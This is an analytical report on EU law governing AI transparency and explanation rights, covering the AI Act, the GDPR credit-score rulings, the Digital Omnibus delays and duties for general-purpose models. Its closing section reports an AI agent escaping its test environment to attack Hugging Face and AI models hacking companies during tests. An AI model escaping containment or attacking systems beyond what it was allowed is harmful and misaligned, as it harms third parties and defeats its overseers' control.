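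### Does Article 13 require an explainable model?

Researchers disagree about whether good instructions are enough to satisfy Article 13 or whether providers must also make individual outputs explainable, either through the model itself or with an added method.

Schnurr takes the less demanding view that information about a system's characteristics, performance and limits can generally make its outputs interpretable enough, because it helps people infer why the system produced a certain result. Companies would need readable models or post-hoc explanations only in specific cases where nothing else could deal with a severe risk. His reasons are partly practical. Readable models may be less accurate, post-hoc explanations can misrepresent what a model did, and there is no agreed threshold for sufficient interpretability. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, the think tank that published his paper,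 received support or input for the project from members including Amazon and Microsoft, but says the views are his own.

Schnurr draws on Panigutti and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that the Act did not mandate explainable-AI techniques and relied mainly on transparency, documentation and human oversight. They tested this on software that monitors students during exams and found that documentation, instructions and organisational measures could meet the requirements. But they analysed the Commission's 2021 draft. Legislators later added the entries on explaining and interpreting outputs to the list in Article 13(3), so their conclusion is weaker evidence about the final text.

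Nannini reads that final text more strictly. In his view, high-risk systems must be designed to be explainable, so that people can contest individual outputs. But he finds no clear technical standard for a sufficient explanation, and no measure of whether one is relevant, complete or useful. A company could therefore offer token explanations while hiding the important details. Even on his reading, an employer would struggle to prove that a particular explanation was inadequate.

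Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output, which is less than understanding the whole model. "Sufficiently" implies a matter of degree, and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example. This wording does not support a general requirement for interpretable models, and legislators could have written a much plainer rule if they had wanted to keep neural networks out of hiring.

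Good instructions do not guarantee compliance either, because Article 13(1) governs how the company designs and develops the system, and the instructions are a separate duty. If trained recruiters read good instructions and still cannot make sense of the scores, the company has not complied. Compliance therefore depends in large part on what the deployer has to do with the output.

The recruiter in the example has to decide when to overrule a score. A general warning about career breaks would prompt her to look again at the applicant who got 41, but she still would not know whether the break lowered the score or the system had found too little experience of managing staff. Without knowing which, she may overrule the score when the system made no mistake, or fail to correct a real one.

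Schnurr's own remarks about hiring strengthen the case for giving reasons for individual scores. An employer can't check a hiring system's accuracy the way a hospital can check a diagnostic system against confirmed diagnoses, because it never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. Without a trustworthy accuracy figure, the recruiter has more need to see what drove a particular score, provided the explanation is true. Schnurr would allow guidelines for a specific field to require readable models or post-hoc explanations, but under the Act's wording alone, a company could still defend a CV system that has neither.

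### How standards could make "sufficiently" testable

Engineers cannot test whether a system is "sufficiently transparent" without more detail, and EU legislators left much of that detail to technical standards, which the Commission asks European standards organisations to draft. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Companies can choose another route, but must then describe their own solutions in detail in the technical file. If no suitable standard is available, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

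A modest standard might require the instructions to define every score and list the kinds of input that make it less accurate. A more ambitious one might require a trial in which trained recruiters read the instructions, then interpret 50 sample outputs and get a minimum number right. The modest version would be easier to write for all high-risk systems, and adopting it would support the view that documentation is enough. The standard's drafters could therefore settle much of the dispute over Article 13 in practice before any court considers it.

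Schnurr doubts that one standard could set useful thresholds for everything from hiring to medical devices, because what people understand depends on their skills and their task. He recommends standards or guidelines for separate fields that draw on general work such as ISO/IEC 12792, an international classification of the information that makes an AI system transparent. Narrower standards would give the CV company clearer instructions, but they would take more work, and the organisations are already late with the general ones.

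In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By 21 October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. That standard covers how a company organises its work, such as its procedures for testing and keeping records, so a company could follow it carefully and still sell a system whose scores recruiters cannot interpret.

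Some official guidance is also due late. The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines for makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for CV screening begin to apply.

### The postponement and its critics

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, delayed the duties in Articles 11 to 14 and Article 26. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the CV system, a delay of sixteen months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, a delay of twelve months. Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an inspector cannot enforce the delayed duties against the CV company until they start.

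In the preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, legislators cited the missing standards and authorities, and the risk that keeping the original date would make compliance significantly more expensive. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so if CEN and CENELEC miss another deadline, companies will have to interpret "sufficiently transparent" for themselves.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". That description fits the duties covered here. Legislators let more companies use the simplified form for the technical file but did not reword Articles 12, 13, 14 or 26. A company that was unsure in 2024 how much transparency was enough will therefore have the same wording to go by in 2027.

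An applicant could object that the delay leaves people without protections that EU legislators had already promised them. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but they do not require the company to write Article 13 instructions or give the recruiter the tools in Article 14.

For some applicants the gap could last much longer than sixteen months. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, a company that sells even one unit before that date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. By postponing the start date, legislators also allowed more systems to qualify for this exemption.

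A company that launches its CV system in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged to private employers into the 2030s. If the system is intended for public authorities, provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system is unchanged. The exemption may not last long, because companies update software often and a significant design change ends it. But Article 111 and the preamble leave unclear whether retraining the model on new CVs counts as such a change.

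## What explanation can a person demand in the EU?

The job applicant who scored 41 cannot inspect the technical file or the recruiter's instructions, but she can ask why the employer turned her down. Two EU laws could entitle her to an answer. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers decisions that software makes without real human involvement. Two newer directives add rights for borrowers and for people who find work through apps. For now she should rely on the GDPR, because it is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet.

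### The conditions of Article 86

The right belongs to "any affected person subject to a decision" that a deployer has taken. The applicant qualifies because the employer rejected her. She has to ask the employer for the explanation. Article 86 gives her no claim against the software company, even though it usually knows far more about how the score was produced.

Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that screen CVs, score borrowers, price life and health insurance, assess benefit claims, evaluate students or help officials examine asylum applications. The article excludes one Annex III category, safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. It also doesn't cover Annex I products, so a patient cannot use it to ask about the AI in a surgical robot.

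The list includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud, so a customer whose bank closes her account because a fraud model flagged her has no right to an explanation under Article 86. It also omits car insurance, so a driver priced out by an insurer's model has no such right either. A provider may also decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. An authority can overrule that decision, but an affected person may not know about it.

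The right applies only if the employer took the decision "on the basis of the output". A person may take part in the decision, which is the main difference from the GDPR. But recital 171, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* prints beside the article, refers to decisions "based mainly upon the output". In the example, the recruiter looks mainly at applicants who scored above 60, so the score probably determined the outcome for an applicant who scored 41. If she had read all 600 CVs closely and used the scores only to break ties, the employer could argue that the right did not apply.

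The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A refusal of benefits has legal effects because it settles what the state owes someone. A job rejection doesn't change the applicant's legal position, but the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example of a similarly significant effect. Finally, the person must consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the law says "they consider", this condition depends partly on the person's own view. For example, an applicant might suspect that marking applicants down for career breaks disadvantages women, and she would not have to prove it before asking for an explanation.

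If she meets these conditions, the employer owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The employer might reply that its software scores CVs from 0 to 100, that she got 41, and that the recruiter gave priority to scores above 60. This reply describes the system's role well, but it may not cover the main elements of the decision, because she still does not know why she got 41.

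The better reading of Article 86 is that the employer must name the main factors behind a score that decided the outcome, although no court has confirmed this. An employer could defend the short letter by arguing that the article refers to the decision and not to the score. But if the score and the cut-off were enough, the second half of the duty would add almost nothing to the first. Under recital 171, the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights, which the applicant cannot do if she does not know whether her career break counted against her.

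### Exceptions and enforcement

EU or national law can restrict the right, for example in police work. Article 86 also applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 could still cover whatever the other law leaves out.

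Article 86 sets no deadline for answering a request and does not require an employer to give reasons for refusing one. BEUC wants official guidelines to add a short time limit, ask for reasons when a request is refused, and encourage companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. Such guidelines could influence how companies behave, but they could not create a binding deadline.

Penalties for breaching Article 86 are also weak. The amended text in Osborne Clarke provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching listed provisions. These include a deployer's duties under Article 26 but not Article 86. National legislators may set other penalties. The applicant can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account but does not have to obtain an explanation for her.

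### The GDPR and the dispute over its wording

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

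Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process their data) whether it makes such decisions. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, not in either article. The recital lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have.

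Legal scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) took the sceptical side in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, which a company can give in advance, from an explanation of a particular decision, which it can give only afterwards. In their view, the GDPR guaranteed only the general kind. Recitals are not binding, and legislators had considered including a right to an explanation of individual decisions in the binding text but left it out. The phrase "the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover notices that companies normally give before any decision is made. If it means general information there, they argued, it should mean the same in Article 15.

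Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, usually not an engineer, and has to help that person use their other rights. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs information about that particular refusal. Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining a system's logic was so separate from explaining an individual result. Many models always give the same output for the same input, so a sufficiently full account of the logic, together with the person's data, also explains the individual result.

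The sceptics had the stronger argument from the law's drafting history, but EU judges give a lot of weight to a law's purpose, which favoured Selbst and Powles. In two cases about credit scores, the judges largely agreed with Selbst and Powles.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her credit score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, because it considered them trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

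If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans in almost all cases where the applicant's score was too low.

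Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The judges also ruled that the article is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects. A credit agency must therefore meet one of the three exceptions before it produces such scores, and must answer requests under Article 15(1)(h).

The judgment probably helps the job applicant. If the recruiter never opened her CV because of the score, the employer can hardly argue that a person made the decision. The case is harder if the recruiter reads each CV with the score beside it. It is hard to imagine a decision that is based mainly on a score, as recital 171 requires, but does not draw strongly on it. If the courts apply SCHUFA broadly, Article 86 may have little left to cover, because it gives way to the GDPR.

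But the judges treated the score as a separate decision partly because three parties were involved and the lender did not have the information. That reason doesn't apply to a bank that builds its own model and has loan officers review the scores, since the bank has the information itself. Article 86 could matter most in such cases.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

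The second case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but this did not enable her to understand the score. The score it disclosed even suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of the assessment the phone company had acted on.

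The agency disclosed nothing more after losing, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the agency should hand over: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

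In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The court inferred this from the article's purpose, since people cannot effectively contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand. It also used recital 71 to interpret the binding article, which weakens the sceptics' point that a recital alone creates no right. The ruling covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, a limit the sceptics had correctly identified.

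The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The judgment differs here from the expert's list, which would have been more useful to a statistician than to a phone customer. An organisation also cannot refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complicated.

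The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For a model *f*, a person's data *x* and a pass mark *t*, it means looking for a similar set of data *x′* that would have passed:

find *x′* as close as possible to *x* such that f(x′) ≥ t

Suppose an agency starts everyone at 50 points, adds 2 for each year at the current address and subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and a phone company requires 40. A customer with one year at her address and one missed payment gets 37. She would have passed with no missed payment (52 points) or with three years at the same address (41 points). The agency could tell her either of these without revealing its formula. But if it mentions only the missed payment, a recent immigrant would not learn that her short time at the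 address had also counted against her. The judgment does not specify which alternatives an organisation has to mention, so an organisation could formally comply while leaving out the most contestable factor. The problem is worse with opaque models, because post-hoc methods do not always find the true reasons.

### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy, as SAS did when Houston's teachers asked about their scores. Austrian law supported Dun & Bradstreet, because it generally excluded access to personal data where access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides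 and decides how much the person may see.

This arrangement is better for the individual than the outcome in Houston, where the formula stayed secret even from the school district. An authority could compare the explanation with the actual calculation and find out whether an agency had told a customer one thing and a phone company another. But the customer has to trust the authority's conclusion, and the authority checks only if she complains or sues. CK's case had been going on for more than five years when the EU Court of Justice answered, and it then went back to the court in Vienna for a decision.

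### New rights for borrowers and platform workers

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can demand human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also state their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The lender must explain even if a loan officer made the final decision, so the borrower does not need the SCHUFA argument.

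Under the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. They can also talk to a contact person about the reasons. These rights apply to both employees and the self-employed. If a platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for completed work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. It has two weeks to answer a request for review. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law.

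These time limits make the Platform Work Directive the most practical of the four laws for a person who suddenly loses income. But directives, unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, take effect through national legislation. If a country is late in passing that legislation, a courier there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR.

| Law | Trigger | Must the decision be fully automated? | Who must explain | Content |
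|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, but a score can count as the decision | Controller, including a scoring agency | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Such a decision, based mainly on an Annex III system, that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | No | Deployer | Role of the system and main elements of the decision |
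| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessment involving automated processing of personal data | No | Lender | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effect of the processing |
| Platform Work Directive | Decision that an automated system took or supported | No | Platform | Reasons for the decision, in writing for serious ones |

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Going by the text of the AI Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113 sets that as the general date and lists exceptions. The Digital Omnibus changed the exception for Chapter III, which contains the main duties for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, supports this in general terms, stating that the general date is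 unchanged and that the amendment postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system.

Other summaries are accurate about Chapter III but do not settle whether Article 86 applies yet, and they could lead a reader to think that nothing about high-risk systems does. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2027 as the new application date for Annex III systems. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the high-risk rules under Annex III among those that do not apply yet.

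An employer has at least two legal arguments that the right does not apply yet. One is that Article 6(2), which makes the Annex III systems high-risk, is postponed, so no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. This argument is not very convincing, because Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and a court could consult the list.

The other argument, from Article 111(2), is much stronger. That article exempts systems already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, unless they later change significantly. The exemption covers "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers, and it applies to the whole regulation, including Article 86. Read literally, it exempts every employer using a CV system, even one launched tomorrow, until at least December 2027. A private employer whose system never changes significantly might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Some benefit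 claimants could wait nearly four years, until the exemption for public authorities' systems ends.

The applicant could reply that the exemption exists to spare companies from redesigning old products, and that explaining a decision requires no redesign. She could add that Chapter III has no single starting date, since one of its sections has applied since August 2025. Both points are reasonable, but the literal reading fits the words better. If it is correct, nobody can use the right in Article 86 any sooner, even though legislators left that article out of the postponement.

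Even if a court sided with the applicant, the employer might have little to tell her. The provider does not yet have to supply the instructions and information on interpreting scores that Article 13 requires, and the employer does not yet have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. The employer could describe its own procedure and the cut-off of 60. To explain her score of 41, it would need the provider's help, which it can demand only if its contract or another law provides for it. The lender in the SCHUFA case had a similar problem because it could not explain a score that another company had produced. The judges in that case made the agency that produced the score answerable, but Article 86 leaves the duty with the deployer, which here is the employer.

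### The first court references on Article 86

Two courts have already asked the Court of Justice about Article 86, though neither case fits the article well. In November 2024, the Sofia District Court referred a dispute between the phone company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer who had not paid his bills. The customer argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of fees, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

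The Bulgarian court asked 17 questions, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). They include whether a consumer may learn which algorithm produced an invoice and what data it used, and whether a judge can demand the source code. An answer on source code would matter well beyond phone bills. But billing is not among the uses listed in Annex III, and software that multiplies minutes by a tariff may not be an AI system under the Act. The Court of Justice could therefore decide the case without interpreting what the right entitles a person to.

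In the other case, C-245/25, one of the national court's questions, as EU Law Radar reproduces it, is whether Article 86 is satisfied if an expert has checked an AI-generated result using their own professional knowledge. A yes would weaken the right considerably, because a person could be assured that the result was correct without learning the reasons for it. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, May 2026), written when both cases were undecided, said that neither could succeed on Article 86 "at least not yet", and that both had structural problems beyond the timing.

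### Proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR

The Commission also wants to amend the GDPR, in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus package that legislators did not adopt with the AI amendments. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. Under the Commission's wording, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Lenders could then justify automatic refusals more easily, although borrowers could still ask for the logic behind them under Article 15(1)(h).

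Member states have resisted the proposed change to Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise among governments dropped the change. The draft did not bind the European Parliament or end the negotiations. In June 2026, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* said the two parts of the package had "diverged sharply" after negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI part in May. If the governments' draft prevails, Article 22 will keep its present wording and the SCHUFA judgment will continue to apply to it.

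## What does the AI Act require of chatbots, generated content and general-purpose models?

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. A software company built the chatbot on a large language model that it licenses from an AI laboratory. A customer asks whether she can repay her loan early without a fee. The chatbot says yes, but the bank later charges her a €300 fee.

The AI Act already imposes duties on the companies behind that answer. Article 50 requires the software company to make sure the customer knows she is dealing with a machine. Article 53 requires the laboratory to document its model for the authorities and the software company. If the model is among the most powerful, Article 55 also requires the laboratory to test it and reduce the large-scale dangers it may pose. Most of these duties concern disclosure, and none requires anyone to find out why the chatbot gave a wrong answer.

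### Notices and marks under Article 50

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk.

| Situation | Who has the duty | Who receives the information | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or voice assistant | Provider | The person using it | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| Synthetic audio, images, video or text | Provider | Anyone with suitable detection software | That AI generated or altered the content |
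| Deepfake | Deployer | The audience | That AI generated or altered the content |
| AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Readers | That AI wrote or altered it, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| Emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | People exposed to the system | That the system is operating |

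Providers of generative systems have to mark their output in a form that software can detect. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking AI content, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses Content Credentials to attach signed information about a file's origin and SynthID to hide a watermark in the content itself. A screenshot removes the attached information but often preserves the watermark.

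Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. The grace period did not cover the other duties in the table.

The Act's emotion recognition duty covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A shop that uses cameras to read customers' expressions and choose advertisements for them has to put up a notice. If the bank's chatbot guessed from a customer's typed words that she was angry, the bank would not have to notify her of this.

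Each of these duties requires disclosing one fact. A shopper who reads the notice learns that a camera is assessing her mood, but not what led the software to classify her as bored or how often it is wrong. For synthetic media, one fact is usually enough, because someone who sees a fabricated video of a politician needs to know that it is fabricated, and knowing how the network produced it would not help.

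Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches. National authorities handle most of the enforcement, and many countries are behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would act as their single point of contact, a step due in August 2025.

### What providers of general-purpose models must document

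The duties in Article 53 have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

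The laboratory has to keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office on request. The minimum contents listed in Annex XI include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training method, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, the origin of the training data, and the computing power and energy used.

In the bank example, the laboratory might record in the file that the model has 200 billion parameters, and that it was trained first to predict the next word in a large collection of text and then to produce answers that human raters preferred. An official could infer that the model may give false answers confidently, since raters sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one. But the file would not show what happened inside the network when the customer asked about her loan, and Annex XI does not require the laboratory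 to know.

The software company gets a shorter set of documents under Annex XII. They cover the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, how to connect it to other software, how much text it can take in at once, and the type and origin of its training data. The European Commission considers "a good understanding" of the models crucial for downstream companies to integrate them and meet their own obligations, so Article 53 requires the laboratory to make the model's capabilities and limitations clear to these companies.

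However, the minimum list in Annex XII has no entry on test results or on explaining outputs. A company that builds a high-risk product, such as a CV-screening system, on somebody else's model will have to make the scores interpretable for employers, but the documents it receives may contain nothing that helps.

The public gets a summary of the training data. The Commission's template for it covers the main data collections and other sources, and is also meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. For text collected from the internet, larger companies list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. A newspaper can therefore often find out whether its site was a major source, but not whether a particular article was included or how much its articles affect a given answer.

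Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce the technical file or the downstream documents, but they must still publish the public summary and have a copyright policy. They lose this exemption if their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

### The threshold for systemic risk

Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it. A common estimate of this figure is:

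training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total rises to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

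A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that seems equally capable. The threshold is practical because a company can calculate the figure before training starts. But it measures the computation used in training rather than the model's behaviour, and as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation.

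Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents to the AI Office; and to protect the model against theft and attack.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten detailed commitments in its safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. Following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

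Under the Code, a company must send the AI Office a report on a new model by the time it releases the model. The report must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that justification fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Companies normally judge whether risks are acceptable by defining risk levels based on what the model can do. They may also include the model's tendencies in these definitions, but they do not have to explain what causes those tendencies.

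### Reasoning and model internals in the Code

The word "interpretability" does not appear in the safety chapter, but related measures do. Signatories commit to some of these, take others "as appropriate", and can treat the rest as examples.

| Measure | Status in the safety chapter |
|---|---|
| Let outside evaluators read the chain of thought of released models | Commitment, "if available" |
| Analyse the root cause of serious incidents | Commitment, to the best of the company's knowledge |
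| Give evaluation teams access to model internals | As appropriate |
| Monitor chains of thought that outsiders cannot see | Example |
| Filter training data that could make the chain of thought misleading | Example |
| Tell the AI Office if the chain of thought becomes harder to read | Example |
| Study the model with interpretability methods | Absent |
| Explain individual outputs | Absent, apart from the analysis of serious incidents |

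The chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its chain of thought, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one that already passed assessment. But they do not promise to build models that write out their reasoning, or to keep that reasoning readable. A laboratory that switched to a design that reasons in numbers instead of words would have no chain of thought to share.

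Access to model internals is less certain. The chapter lists activations (the numbers a network produces as it processes an input), gradients (which show how small changes would affect the result) and logits (the raw scores from which the model picks its next word). Mechanistic interpretability researchers rely heavily on this data. The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company cannot refuse access merely because granting it is inconvenient. But it can argue that its evaluators do not need the data, or that access would make the model easier to steal.

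The same terms apply to outside evaluators who test a model before release. A company can go without these evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It then has to account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

The root-cause analysis comes closest to a duty to explain behaviour. After a serious incident, the company must describe the outputs that led to it and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The company could report that an instruction got past a filter, without knowing why the model responded as it did.

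The chapter also lists a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories draw on that list when they identify risks, so they should at least consider whether a model's opacity makes other dangers worse. They could then respond with more monitoring or tighter access limits, without reducing the opacity.

Interpretability could still become an obligation without any change to the text. Signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the chapter defines as the forefront of research and technology. If inspecting a model's internals became part of leading evaluation practice, a company that skipped it would find it hard to argue that it had met this standard. The chapter's current examples of evaluation methods, such as question sets, benchmarks, simulations and attempts to break a model's safeguards,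 mostly test what a model does.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce all of this since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any further information it needs to assess compliance. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, after which the company risks a fine. The Commission can also fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers.

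Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when the information it received is insufficient or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

An interface lets evaluators send the model thousands of questions and study its answers. As with the high-risk rules, source code would reveal less about the model's internal workings than its activations and learned weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover activations and weights, although a company could dispute that. Even with full access, the evaluators would have to interpret the model themselves, because Article 92 does not oblige the provider to have an explanation ready.

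Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concerns about it. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of Article 50.

These powers had some effect before they began. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that when Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine its Claude Mythos model, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it had access "if needed" from August.

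### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers during a series of hacking incidents involving AI models. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had informed them before going public, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

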